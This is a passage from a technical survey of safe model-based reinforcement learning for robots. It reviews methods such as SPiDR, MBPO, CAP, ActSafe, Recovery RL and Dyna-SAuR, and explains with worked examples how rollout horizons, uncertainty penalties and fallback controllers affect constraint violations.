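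SPiDR's caution did not noticeably reduce its performance. On the car, it earned more reward than domain randomization, whose faster policies often overshot the goal. Slower driving may also explain how SPiDR coped with the missing tyre forces. If the simulators disagree more at high speed, the penalty slows the car, which reduces skidding. The researchers did not test this explanation, but in a simulated pole-balancing task they found that disagreement generally increased with the size of the action.

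They also tried lowering the budget in simulation without any disagreement penalty. On the real car, a simulated budget of 7.5 reduced the cost, but not enough. Even a simulated budget of zero failed, because the algorithm never found a policy with zero cost. A lower budget also makes the policy more cautious in states that the simulator predicts well.

The success on the robots depended partly on tuning $\lambda$ in real trials. As and colleagues recommend starting with a value that makes the penalty about as large as the ordinary cost, then lowering it in real trials until the measured cost is close to the budget. On the car, they tested values of 0, 45, 55, 60 and 65, and report good performance within the budget at 45. They argue that the first deployment is safe if the initial value is large enough, and that later trials only improve performance. But simulation alone can't confirm that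 the initial value is large enough, and lowering it in real trials could cause a violation.

The number of trials is also small. A policy with a 5% chance of a severe crash on each trip would complete five trips without one 77% of the time, and 25 trips without one 28% of the time. The tests are good evidence that SPiDR greatly reduced the average cost on these two machines, but weak evidence about rare accidents.

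In a wider set of simulation tests, As and colleagues used six tasks whose dynamics differed between training and testing. In one task, the training simulators fixed the robot's mass and damping, but in testing the mass was up to 5% higher and the damping up to 40% lower. SPiDR stayed within the budget on all six tasks, and domain randomization exceeded it on every one. On the three tasks where the researchers varied the ensemble's size, eight simulators were enough to stay within budget.

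### Violations and lost performance in hardware tests

Few studies of the sim-to-real gap report whether a robot kept to a safety limit. *Impact of Static Friction on Sim2Real in Robotic Reinforcement Learning* reports how well SaturnLite walked, and the reward for Minitaur favoured speed and low energy use. A robot that walks more slowly than its simulation predicted has performed worse, but it may not have broken a safety limit.

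*One Filter to Deploy Them All* addresses safety more directly, using a filter that overrides a walking robot's controller when necessary to keep the robot safe. The filter responds to new obstacles and estimates disturbances while the robot moves, so it can adjust to some effects that the original model left out. In tests on a physical Go1, it protected several different controllers during fast movement around obstacles. These tests provide evidence about avoiding hazards at run time, but they don't measure how far a policy trained in simulation would exceed a cost budget.

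In the SPiDR experiments, some failures did not count as constraint violations. When the Go1 was trained with RAMU, a competing method that used a single simulator setting, it followed its commands in only 12% of trials and fell in the rest. With SPiDR, it completed every trial without falling. Falling can damage a robot, but the Go1's constraint covered only its joint positions, so a fall by itself did not add to the cost.

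Conversely, a policy can perform well and still violate a constraint. On the Go1, domain randomization and SPiDR lost about the same amount of reward between simulation and reality, but only one of them stayed within the joint limit. An engineer who measured only reward would have judged them equally good.

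## Short rollouts and what they cannot see

Prediction errors grow along a rollout, so an engineer can limit them by stopping each rollout after a few steps. This works well for learning to earn reward, but it can hide safety problems. A short rollout can end after an accident has become unavoidable but before it happens, in which case even a perfect model would not predict it.

### Branching from real states

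Many earlier algorithms began each rollout where the task begins, so the model had to predict the whole task. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, start rollouts from states the agent has actually visited. Their algorithm, model-based policy optimization (MBPO), works as follows:

1. The agent acts in the environment and stores every transition.
2. The algorithm fits several neural networks to the stored transitions.
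3. It draws stored states at random and runs the current policy for $k$ imagined steps from each one. A randomly chosen network makes each prediction.
4. It updates the policy on the imagined transitions, 20 to 40 times for every real step.

The stored states come from all stages of the task, so short rollouts can cover a task of 1,000 steps. On a simulated four-legged robot, MBPO did as well after 300,000 real steps as a leading model-free method did after 3 million.

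On a hopping robot, gradually increasing the rollout length $k$ from 1 to 15 gave the best results, but single-step rollouts kept much of the benefit. The model was accurate enough for 200-step rollouts, yet policies trained on them did worse. At 500 steps, the predictions were too inaccurate to learn from. The returns predicted by the model were also highly correlated with the real returns, and Janner and colleagues suggest that a policy trained on short rollouts may not exploit the model at all. The experiments set no cost limit, and a high correlation is only weak evidence that a policy would stay within one. The model in the earlier example halved every cost, so its predictions were perfectly correlated with the real costs but too low.

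The paper also gives a bound that explains why some intermediate length can be best. Let $J(\pi)$ be the real return of the new policy. Let $J_k(\pi)$ be the return when the old policy acts in the real environment up to a branching point and the new policy then acts in the model for $k$ steps. The bound simplifies to

$$J(\pi)\;\ge\;J_k(\pi)-2r_{\max}\Big[\frac{\gamma^k\varepsilon_\pi}{(1-\gamma)^2}+\frac{k\,\varepsilon_m}{1-\gamma}\Big],$$

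where $\varepsilon_\pi$ limits the total variation between the two policies' actions and $\varepsilon_m$ limits the model's average one-step error under the new policy. Longer rollouts reduce the error from using the old policy's states but add model error. One more step improves the bound as long as $\gamma^k\varepsilon_\pi>\varepsilon_m$. With $\gamma=0.99$, $\varepsilon_\pi=0.1$ and $\varepsilon_m=0.09$, the best length is 11.

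An engineer normally knows the model's error only under the old policy. A bound based on this error must add $2\varepsilon_\pi$ to it, and an extra step then always adds more error than it removes, so the best rollout length is zero. Janner and colleagues therefore measured how fast the error actually grows as the policy changes. It grew more slowly when the model had more data, and they take this as a justification for short rollouts.

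The bound is too loose to use as a safety margin. In the example above, it allows a gap of 1,989 at $k=11$ and 2,000 at $k=0$, but the return cannot exceed 100 if rewards lie between 0 and 1.

### Why a rough model calls for a shorter horizon

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, had already found that planning less far ahead can produce a better policy when the model comes from limited data. They judge policies with a fixed discount factor $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$ but let the planner use a smaller one, $\gamma$. If $n$ is the number of observations per state and action, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the planner loses at most

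$$R_{\max}\Big(\frac{1}{1-\gamma_{\text{eval}}}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big)+\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2|S||A||\Pi_\gamma|}{\delta}} .$$

The difference in brackets is how many steps the planner cuts from its effective horizon. The square-root term covers model error, which matters less as $\gamma$ falls or $n$ rises.

$|\Pi_\gamma|$ is the number of policies that could be optimal under some set of transition probabilities. At $\gamma=0$ only the immediate reward counts, so without ties there is one such policy. With ten states and two actions, the number rises to at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies as $\gamma$ approaches 1. A short horizon therefore leaves fewer policies that model errors could make look optimal, much as comparing fewer plans weakens the optimizer's curse.

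Jiang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 random problems of that size, with $\gamma_{\text{eval}}=0.99$. As the planner's discount factor rose, its policies kept performing better in the model, but in the real environment they improved and then got worse. With more data, the best discount factor moved closer to 0.99.

These tests measured average reward. Ignoring the distant future to reduce errors may be reasonable for that measure, but it can be a bad choice for a safety constraint. At $\gamma=0.9$, a collision 40 steps away gets about 1.5% of the weight of an immediate one.

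### A collision beyond the last step

A car travelling at 10 m/s that can brake at 5 m/s² needs 2 seconds and 10 m to stop. If an obstacle is 8 m ahead, a collision is already unavoidable. Even if the car brakes at once, it hits the obstacle after 1.1 seconds, at 4.5 m/s.

With steps of 0.05 seconds, a 10-step rollout covers half a second. In that time the car travels 4.4 m if it brakes and 5 m if it doesn't. Neither rollout reaches the obstacle, so both have a predicted cost of zero, and every prediction in them is correct.

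A rollout can detect every situation in which braking is too late only if it covers the vehicle's full stopping time, which is 40 steps at 10 m/s and 80 steps at 20 m/s. Ten steps are enough only up to 2.5 m/s. A slippery road that halves the braking force doubles the number of steps needed at any speed.

Model error, however, limits how long the horizon can be. If errors grow as fast as they did for the reversing trailer, the bound on the position error reaches 4.4 m after 40 steps. The horizon must be at least as long as the stopping time, which may exceed the maximum that model error allows. The safe horizon in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* is a maximum of this kind.

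Starting rollouts from stored states helps to some extent. If the stored data include a car moving at 10 m/s only 4 m from an obstacle, a 10-step rollout from that state contains the collision, and a cost critic can propagate the collision's cost back to earlier states. But data from a careful driver contain no such states.

### Penalizing states with no way out

Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) build on MBPO to address this problem in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*. They call a state irrecoverable if it is not yet a violation but every sequence of actions leads to one. Their central assumption is that the violation then follows within $H^*$ steps. For the car, $H^*$ is 40.

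They want a penalty large enough that an agent never prefers an action that leads to a violation. After a violation, the agent receives a reward of $-C$ at every step forever. At best, a doomed plan earns $r_{\max}$ for $H^*$ steps before the penalty starts. At worst, a safe plan earns $r_{\min}$ forever. The safe plan is always better if

$$C>\frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H^*}}-r_{\max}.$$

With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, $C$ must exceed 0.11 for $H^*=10$, 0.50 for $H^*=40$ and 151 for $H^*=500$. If an engineer assumes $H^*=10$ and sets $C$ just above 0.11, but $H^*$ is actually 40, a plan that crashes can earn a discounted reward of 33 before the crash and lose only 7 afterwards, for a total of 26. A safe plan may earn nothing, in which case the best policy is one that crashes, even if the model is perfect.

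Thomas and colleagues assume that a learned model predicts a set of possible next states that always includes the true one. The agent values each action by the worst state in the set. If some action's value is at least what a safe plan is sure to earn, the agent's choice is safe. Far from the data, the set may have to be so large that no action's value reaches that threshold.

The proof requires deterministic dynamics. An appendix sketches an extension to random dynamics. There, an action is too risky if the chance of a violation is at least $p$, and every such action leads to a violation within $H$ steps with probability at least $q$. The condition on $C$ then requires $q\gamma^H>p$. But the paper notes that $q$ cannot exceed $p$, so no penalty can meet the condition.

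The algorithm Thomas and colleagues tested departs from their theory. It averages over several models because taking the worst case was too conservative and hampered exploration. It uses 10-step rollouts, which worked slightly better than 5-step ones. They say the rollout should ideally be longer than $H^*$, but $H^*$ is unknown and longer rollouts accumulate more error.

They ran the algorithm on four simulated robots, where a violation meant falling over or, for the running cheetah, touching the ground with its head. Over five runs per method, it matched or beat four model-free safe learning methods, with a fraction of their violations. Ordinary MBPO learned about as fast but had more violations. A larger $C$ reduced violations and slowed learning. The comparison may understate the other methods, because the researchers tuned two shared safety settings for one of them and reused the values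 for the rest. The results support using the penalty to reduce violations, though some still occurred during training.

### Leaving the rest to a critic

A planner can also add an estimate of all later cost to the end of each rollout:

$$\hat C=\sum_{t=0}^{k-1}\gamma^t\hat c_t+\gamma^k\hat V_c(\hat s_k).$$

The critic $\hat V_c$ can in principle include the cost of a collision however far ahead it is. But with $k=10$ and $\gamma=0.99$, about 90% of any error in the critic remains in the total. After ten steps of braking, the car from the example is 3.6 m from the obstacle and still moving at 7.5 m/s. If the recordings contain no similar state, the critic may return almost zero, and cost critics tend to underestimate cost anyway. The critic also receives the last predicted state, where the model's error is usually largest.

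A short horizon can be enough if the controller has a good function for evaluating the last state it predicts. *Probabilistically safe and efficient model-based reinforcement learning* (2025) compares a controller that plans 12 steps ahead with one that plans a single step. The one-step controller uses a learned estimate of later cost, along with barrier functions, which limit how fast a system may approach an unsafe boundary. Over 1,000 episodes, both controllers had violation rates of 0.08% to 0.10% and similar total costs.

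For the car, a barrier function could be the distance to the obstacle minus the stopping distance, $x-v^2/(2a)$. At 8 m it equals −2 m, which reveals the danger without any rollout. But the function needs the correct braking rate $a$. If it assumes 5 m/s² on a road where the car can brake at only 2.5 m/s², it equals +2 m when the car is 12 m away, although the car needs 20 m to stop.

Planning a few more steps ahead can still help. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a planner that adds the agent's estimate of long-term reward to the end of each plan, while a separate safety system intervenes when necessary. In one navigation task, a five-step planner earned substantially more reward than a one-step planner and triggered the safety system less. A nine-step planner eventually performed the same as the five-step one.

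### Horizons that adapt to model error

A fixed rollout length $k$ is too long where the model is inaccurate and shorter than necessary where it is accurate. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) therefore uses a learned estimate of the accumulated model error around each state to set the planning horizon.

Zanger, Daaboul and Zöllner (2021), in *Safe Continuous Control with Constrained Model-Based Policy Optimization*, bring this idea to a cost budget. In their analysis, the model only has to predict how a policy update changes the cost, so its error matters less when the update is small. They measure uncertainty at each step as $D(s,a)$, the average KL divergence between the predictions of several models, and end a rollout before

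$$\sum_{t=0}^{h}D(s_t,a_t)$$

exceeds a limit $d_H$. With a limit of 1, a rollout can make 20 predictions where $D$ is 0.05 but only 4 where it is 0.25. To choose the limit, they train a first model on a little data and add up its disagreement over a chosen starting horizon. They also cap the average disagreement by mixing more real data into training when it rises.

In the three simulated test tasks, robots had to keep away from walls or a moving obstacle, or stay inside a corridor. The table shows the total cost, in thousands, that each method incurred before it found a policy that met the constraint and reached a set return.

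| Task | Adaptive rollouts | Best method without a model |
|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, walls | 18 | 385 |
| Running cheetah, moving obstacle | 58 | 100 |
| Four-legged robot, corridor | 107 | 1,548 |

Most of the reduction in total cost probably comes from faster learning. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer real steps, but total cost on the cheetah task fell by less than half, so its cost per step there was probably higher. Zanger and colleagues report that the method kept to the limit slightly less consistently during training, and they attribute this to the poor early value estimates that short rollouts produce. They ran their method four times and each of the others twice.

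They also compared adaptive rollouts with fixed schedules that lengthened rollouts from 3 to 15 or from 5 to 25 steps. The fixed schedules often made the value estimates break down, either temporarily or permanently. The researchers connect this to the critic's reliance on its own predictions when rollouts are short. The method did poorly in preliminary tests on Safety Gym, a common set of safety tasks in which the robot observes only part of its surroundings.

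Ending a rollout when the models disagree can hide constraint violations. Suppose the models agree until the delivery robot is 1 m from the pillar, then disagree. Every rollout stops before contact, so the imagined cost never includes the collision, and only the critic's estimate could include it.

Later work on horizons has mostly tried to increase reward. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) adapts MBPO's rollouts to where the model is reliable. *HaM-World* (2026) varies the planning horizon of an already trained model and finds that the best value is between 6 and 14 steps on four tasks. At 20 steps, reward on three of the four tasks was 9% to 86% lower than at the model's standard horizon.

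*The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) may add to the evidence that a model's one-step error poorly predicts how well it works for planning. The paper compares three versions of a world model on a task that involves moving between two rooms. The least accurate version was the best at reaching distant goals. It succeeded in 23 trials where the original release failed, and failed in 2 where the original release succeeded. The versions also differed in how many past observations they used, so accuracy may not explain the difference in success.

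### Summing imagined cost over 10 to 20 steps

*Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov, 2026) splits a long task into short ones. A high-level policy picks a subgoal 10 or 20 steps ahead, and a low-level policy tries to reach it. To train the low-level policy, the algorithm rolls it out in a learned model for a random number of steps, fewer than the number allowed per subgoal. A classifier then estimates whether the last imagined state is safe.

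The researchers also tried adding up the imagined cost of every step, but training became less stable and the policies less safe. They attribute this to exploding gradients, particularly over 10 to 20 steps, and to accumulating prediction errors. They report no figures for this comparison, so it is unclear how large the effect was or which problem mattered more.

Without the high-level policy, the same approach incurred much higher costs on a navigation task. Its rollouts were limited to 10 steps, and Gorbov and colleagues could not lengthen them because the model's predictions diverged. With subgoals, a high-level cost critic estimates later costs.

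In a maze with a cost limit of 25, the full method reached the goal in 88% of trials at an average cost of 15.2 ± 17.3. SafeDreamer's average cost was 13, but it never reached the goal. The paper reports that the full method stayed within the limit in every run, but if ±17.3 is the standard deviation between the five runs, at least one must have exceeded 25.

A planner that uses subgoals still has to look as far ahead as the stopping distance. A point 5 m ahead of the car is a safe position, and the car can reach it within 10 steps without hitting anything. But if the subgoal specifies only a position, the car can arrive there at 10 m/s, with 3 m left to stop.

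## Penalties and fallbacks triggered by uncertainty

Besides ending a rollout early, an estimate of where the model is likely to be wrong can make the agent more careful in those places. The usual estimate is ensemble disagreement, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. An engineer trains several networks on the same recordings from different random starting weights and measures the variance of their predictions. SPiDR does much the same with its simulators. The networks usually agree on steps that resemble many recorded ones, but the variance tends to be larger elsewhere because the data do not force them to agree.

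During training, an algorithm can add uncertainty to the predicted cost, so that the policy learns to avoid unfamiliar actions. At run time, a monitor can check each action the policy proposes and substitute a safer one when the uncertainty is too high.

### Adding uncertainty to predicted cost

Ma and colleagues work out how large a training penalty has to be. Suppose $u(s,a)$ is at least the total variation between the real and predicted next states, and $\beta$ is at least the largest possible remaining cost. Then

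$$C(\pi,f^*)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{\hat f}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(c(s_t,a_t)+\gamma\beta\,u(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big].$$

The average on the right is over imagined rollouts, so an algorithm can estimate it without running the policy on a robot. Any policy that keeps this average within the budget also stays within the budget in reality. As with SPiDR's penalty for disagreement between simulators, a policy can avoid this penalty by staying on familiar routes.

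In a task with finitely many states and actions, Ma and colleagues calculate $u$ from $n$, the number of times the data contain a given state and action:

$$u=\sqrt{\frac{|S|}{8n}\ln\frac{4|S||A|}{\delta}} .$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, this value is large enough everywhere. For 64 states, four actions and $\delta=0.05$, the value is 0.89 after 100 observations and 0.09 after 10,000. If $\gamma=0.99$ and each step costs at most 1, $\beta$ is 100, so even the smaller value adds about 9 to a step's cost. Ma and colleagues concede that such a penalty may leave no policy within budget.

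Their practical method, Conservative and Adaptive Penalty (CAP), replaces the theoretical factor with an adjustable weight $\kappa$. After each episode in the real environment, it compares the measured cost with the budget $d$:

$$\kappa\;\leftarrow\;\max\big(0,\;\kappa+\alpha\,(C_{\text{measured}}-d)\big).$$

With $\alpha=0.01$ and a budget of 25, an episode that costs 40 raises $\kappa$ by 0.15, and one that costs 20 lowers it by 0.05. A Lagrange multiplier set from measured cost moves in the same direction, but it multiplies the predicted cost, so it has no effect on an action whose predicted cost is zero. CAP can still give that action a high cost if the model is uncertain about it. However, $\kappa$ rises only after the agent has exceeded the budget.

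### What the adaptive penalty achieved

Ma and colleagues first tested CAP on 100 random 8-by-8 grids, with 30 rounds of learning on each. It never chose a policy that exceeded the cost limit, and it ended close to the best possible reward. Planning without a penalty also ended near the best reward but had the most violations during learning. With fixed weights, the average cost was within the limit from the second round on, but violations kept accumulating because a weight large enough for one grid was too small for another. The theorem doesn't cover these results because the tested version used the adjustable weight.

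They also tested CAP on a simulated running cheetah with a speed limit and on a racing game played from images, where each step with a skidding wheel has a cost of 1 and the cost limit is zero. An episode lasts 1,000 steps. The two comparison methods, PPO-Lagrangian and FOCOPS, learn without a model.

| Task and method | Training episodes | Final reward | Final cost | Episodes over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
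| Cheetah (limit 152), CAP | 100 | 1,456 | 144 | 1.7 |
| Cheetah, PPO-Lagrangian | 1,000 | 1,437 | 151 | 108 |
| Cheetah, FOCOPS | 1,000 | 1,591 | 160 | 203 |
| Racing (limit 0), CAP | 200 | 21.7 | 0.4 | 93 |
| Racing, PPO-Lagrangian | 1,000 | −3.2 | 0.0 | 101 |
| Racing, FOCOPS | 1,000 | 23.4 | 0.8 | 581 |

On the cheetah task, CAP needed a tenth of the experience and exceeded the limit in fewer than 2 of its 100 episodes. The other methods had no violations in their first 100 episodes, but only because they had not yet learned to run. In the racing game, CAP skidded in 47% of its episodes, while FOCOPS skidded in 86% of its first 200. PPO-Lagrangian stopped skidding after its first 200 episodes, but it scored worse than random driving.

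Fixed weights did worse on both tasks. With $\kappa$ at 0 or 0.1, costs and violations were often too high, and with $\kappa$ at 10 the agent barely learned to earn reward.

In the cheetah task, CAP based its penalty on the largest spread that any single network predicted for the next state. This spread includes ordinary randomness, which more data can't remove. It doesn't measure disagreement between networks, so it is small whenever each network predicts a narrow spread, even if their predictions conflict. In the racing task, CAP based the penalty on disagreement between networks that predict the next latent state.

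### Planning for the worst plausible model

*ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) requires a policy to meet the cost budget in every model that is consistent with the data. If five such models predict costs of 12, 15, 18, 21 and 34 for a policy, it fails a budget of 25 because of the highest prediction, even though the average is 20. Among the policies that pass, the method first picks those with the most uncertain rollouts, because these provide the most information. As uncertainty shrinks, more policies pass, and the method then switches to maximizing reward.

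Checking every plausible model is usually impossible. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* draws $M$ models at random and requires the policy to meet a slightly reduced budget in each. Its guarantee needs at least one of them to be within a distance $\zeta$ of the true dynamics everywhere, which holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

$$M\;\ge\;\frac{\ln\delta}{\ln\!\big(1-e^{-d_x(B^2/2+\phi(\zeta))}\big)} .$$

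Here $d_x$ is the number of state variables, $B$ limits how far the true dynamics can be from the initial model, and $\phi(\zeta)$ is positive and grows as $\zeta$ shrinks. With 45 state variables, $B=1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the formula requires at least 18 billion models. The paper acknowledges that the bound can be large but reports that far fewer models were enough in practice.

Both guarantees assume that the engineer already has a safe policy to start from, that random disturbances follow a normal distribution, and that the true dynamics are smooth, with a known limit on their complexity. The guarantees apply to Gaussian processes, statistical models that give a range of plausible functions through the data. The neural-network versions use the same idea without the proof. ActSafe's version for camera images also begins with 200,000 steps of data collection during which the agent does not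 have to be safe.

With Gaussian processes, both methods avoided violations while learning to swing up a pendulum and to balance a pole on a cart. Versions that planned with only the average model violated the constraints. ActSafe's caution reduced its reward somewhat in these tests. On navigation tasks with camera images, it had far fewer violations than earlier methods but earned slightly less reward than LAMBDA.

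*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* also reports a test on a remote-controlled race car that makes 60 decisions per second. After training on recorded trips, the car kept learning on the track. In three repetitions, it earned more reward than the starting policy and met the cost limit throughout. A version that constrained only the average of its cost critics incurred higher costs.

### Handing control to a fallback

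A penalty can't help once the robot is somewhere the policy never expected to be. A run-time fallback for the delivery robot could work like this, with invented numbers:

1. **Signal:** before each action, five models predict the robot's position one second ahead. On familiar routes their predictions differ by about 1 cm.
2. **Threshold:** the engineer sets the limit at 5 cm, after comparing disagreement with actual error on held-out trips.
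3. **Handover:** beside the pillar the predictions differ by 8 cm, so the monitor blocks the policy's next command.
4. **Safe action:** a simple controller brakes and backs out the way the robot came.
5. **Return:** the policy regains control when the difference has stayed below 3 cm for a second. If the return threshold were also 5 cm, the robot could switch back and forth at the boundary.

Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, use the same sequence with a different signal. They train a task policy to earn reward and a recovery policy to reduce the risk of a violation. A critic estimates the risk of each proposed action:

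$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a)=c+(1-c)\,\gamma_{\text{risk}}\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_{\text{risk}}(s',a')\big],$$

where $c$ is 1 if the state is already a violation and 0 otherwise. If the estimate is above a threshold, the recovery policy acts instead. The task policy regains control as soon as it proposes an action that passes.

When the recovery policy overrides the task policy's action, the algorithm records the outcome as if the task policy's action had caused it. Otherwise the task policy would never learn the result of proposing that action and might keep proposing it.

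The critic and the recovery policy first learn from recorded violations, which people can collect under supervision. On six simulated tasks, the method traded off task successes and violations 2 to 20 times more efficiently than the best of five earlier methods. On a physical surgical robot that had to avoid obstacles seen by an overhead camera, the factor was 3. These ratios don't measure how many violations remained.

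Predicted risk and model uncertainty can lead to different decisions. In a familiar but dangerous state, the critic can trigger a fallback by predicting high risk even though the models agree. The critic may wrongly predict almost no risk in an unfamiliar state, where disagreement between the models could still trigger the fallback.

### Learning a safety filter in the model

*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) penalizes both failure and uncertainty. Its method, Dyna-SAuR, trains a safety filter on rollouts simulated by an ensemble of seven networks. The filter receives a reward of 1 for each simulated step that is both safe and certain enough. If a rollout reaches a failure or an uncertain region, the filter receives −100 and the rollout ends.

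The filter rules out part of the range of possible actions and executes the allowed action closest to the policy's choice. In the task of balancing a pole on a cart, the action is a force between −1 and 1. If the policy chooses 0.2 and the filter allows only forces of 0.5 or more, the cart receives 0.5. Training also includes a small penalty if the filter rules out too many actions.

In each round, the algorithm fits the model to all the data collected so far, then trains a new filter and a new policy. The filtered policy then collects another 40,000 steps. With more data, the model's uncertainty is low in more places, so the next filter can allow more actions.

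Over ten runs per task, Dyna-SAuR had at least 100 times fewer failures than the other methods on both the cart and a simulated two-legged walker. On the cart, it failed at most once per run. It earned more reward than the other safe methods on the cart and about as much as PPO-Lagrangian on the walker. A model-based method without a safety mechanism earned more reward than Dyna-SAuR on both tasks.

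These counts exclude the initial data, which came from controllers that had no safety constraints and took a random action at every other step. The cart needed 30,000 steps of this data and the walker 4 million. On a physical robot making 50 decisions per second, 4 million steps would take about 22 hours. Eisele and colleagues note that recordings from any other controller could replace this data, and they gave the competing methods the same number of uncounted steps.

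### Models that are wrong together

Suppose someone has waxed the corridor floor, the robot can't detect the change, and every recorded trip was on a dry floor. All five models predict the same short stopping distance. Because they agree, no penalty or fallback is triggered, and the robot hits the pillar.

The effect of shared errors is easy to calculate. If each of $k$ models has an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and every pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, then *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Ensembles* (2020) gives the mean squared error of their average as

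$$\big(1+\rho(k-1)\big)\frac{\sigma^2}{k}.$$

Under the same assumptions, the average disagreement is $(1-\rho)(k-1)\sigma^2/k$, and its square root gives the typical spread of the predictions. For five models with independent errors, the spread used as a warning signal is $0.89\sigma$, about twice the typical error of the average prediction, $0.45\sigma$. At a correlation of 0.9, the error rises to $0.96\sigma$ and the spread falls to $0.28\sigma$, less than a third of the error.

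*The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) measured how well disagreement among five latent models ranks prediction error. The correlation was 0.68 when the actions came from a policy trained for the task, but only 0.03 when they were random. Sampling planners start from random action sequences, so disagreement may be least informative at the start of their search.

CAP's feedback can't fix an error that all the models share, because increasing $\kappa$ has no effect when $u$ is zero. Measuring similarity to the training data can help. In the latent models, combining this measure with disagreement ranked errors better than disagreement alone. Comparing predictions with measurements, as in the earlier clearance check, can also help, although it would reveal the waxed floor only after the robot had braked and slid too far.

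Comparing more plans makes it more likely that an error shared by the models will let an over-budget plan pass the check. In the earlier example, twenty plans each have a real cost of 30 against a budget of 25. Suppose disagreement between the models adds a penalty of 10 to eighteen of them, while the models agree on the other two. The chance that at least one plan passes falls from 97% to 31%, and the two unpenalized plans account for 93% of the expected false passes. With 200 plans in the same proportions, the chance rises to 98%. As with cost critics, a second model trained on separate trips would catch some of these errors.

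Low disagreement has sometimes been a reliable sign of accuracy. Eisele and colleagues checked Dyna-SAuR's models of the cart on two grids of states, and every prediction the method classed as reliable had an error below 0.01. The check covered one training run on a simple system.

An uncertainty signal can rank errors correctly and still be a poor basis for a threshold. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) found that disagreement in a released robot world model correlated with rollout error, with a correlation of at least 0.58 at each of five depths. As the title suggests, the size of the disagreement can still be misleading. If a spread of 2 cm usually accompanies an error of 10 cm, a 5 cm threshold on the spread allows errors of up to about 25 cm. Held-out trajectories can be used to correct the scale, but only for the kinds of situation they contain.

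### Late alarms, unsafe stops and idle robots

A correct alarm can still come too late. If a collision is certain in $n$ steps and $\gamma_{\text{risk}}=0.9$, a perfect critic in Recovery RL returns $0.9^n$. With a threshold of 0.2, the alarm goes off only when the collision is at most 15 steps away, but the car in the earlier braking example needs 40 steps to stop. Raising $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ to 0.99 would solve this, since $0.99^{40}$ is 0.67. A monitor that uses disagreement likewise has to check the model's predictions at least one stopping distance ahead.

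The two-legged walker has a height limit, and once it has jumped too hard, it can't avoid a violation, so the filter must act before take-off. Eisele and colleagues train the filter with an effective horizon of 100 steps and start many imagined rollouts 20 to 100 steps before an earlier failure, when a correction may still work.

Stopping is dangerous for some robots. A quadrotor that cuts its motors falls 1.2 m in half a second, and a walking robot that freezes in mid-stride may fall over. Such robots need a fallback that keeps them hovering or balanced. Recovery RL learns one, and Dyna-SAuR changes each action only as much as its filter requires, so the robot can keep walking. But a learned fallback takes over in unusual situations, where it may have little training data, so an engineer has to test it from those situations as well as from rest.

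A threshold that is too low leaves the robot idle and keeps it from collecting the data that would make the model more certain. If 1% of ordinary steps trigger a false alarm, 87% of 200-step trips include at least one. Dyna-SAuR's models of the cart were accurate in a much larger region than the method treated as reliable, so its filter ruled out some actions unnecessarily.

The remedy is to explore from the edge of what is known to be safe. ActSafe does this by choosing the most uncertain of its safe policies. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* requires each new policy to encounter a minimum amount of uncertainty, and stops exploring when no safe policy meets that minimum. Dyna-SAuR expands its trusted region as it collects data, which let the cart reach a goal far from the initial data. On the walker, reward levelled off early, and Eisele and colleagues conclude that expanding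 the region efficiently is still difficult when the state has many variables.
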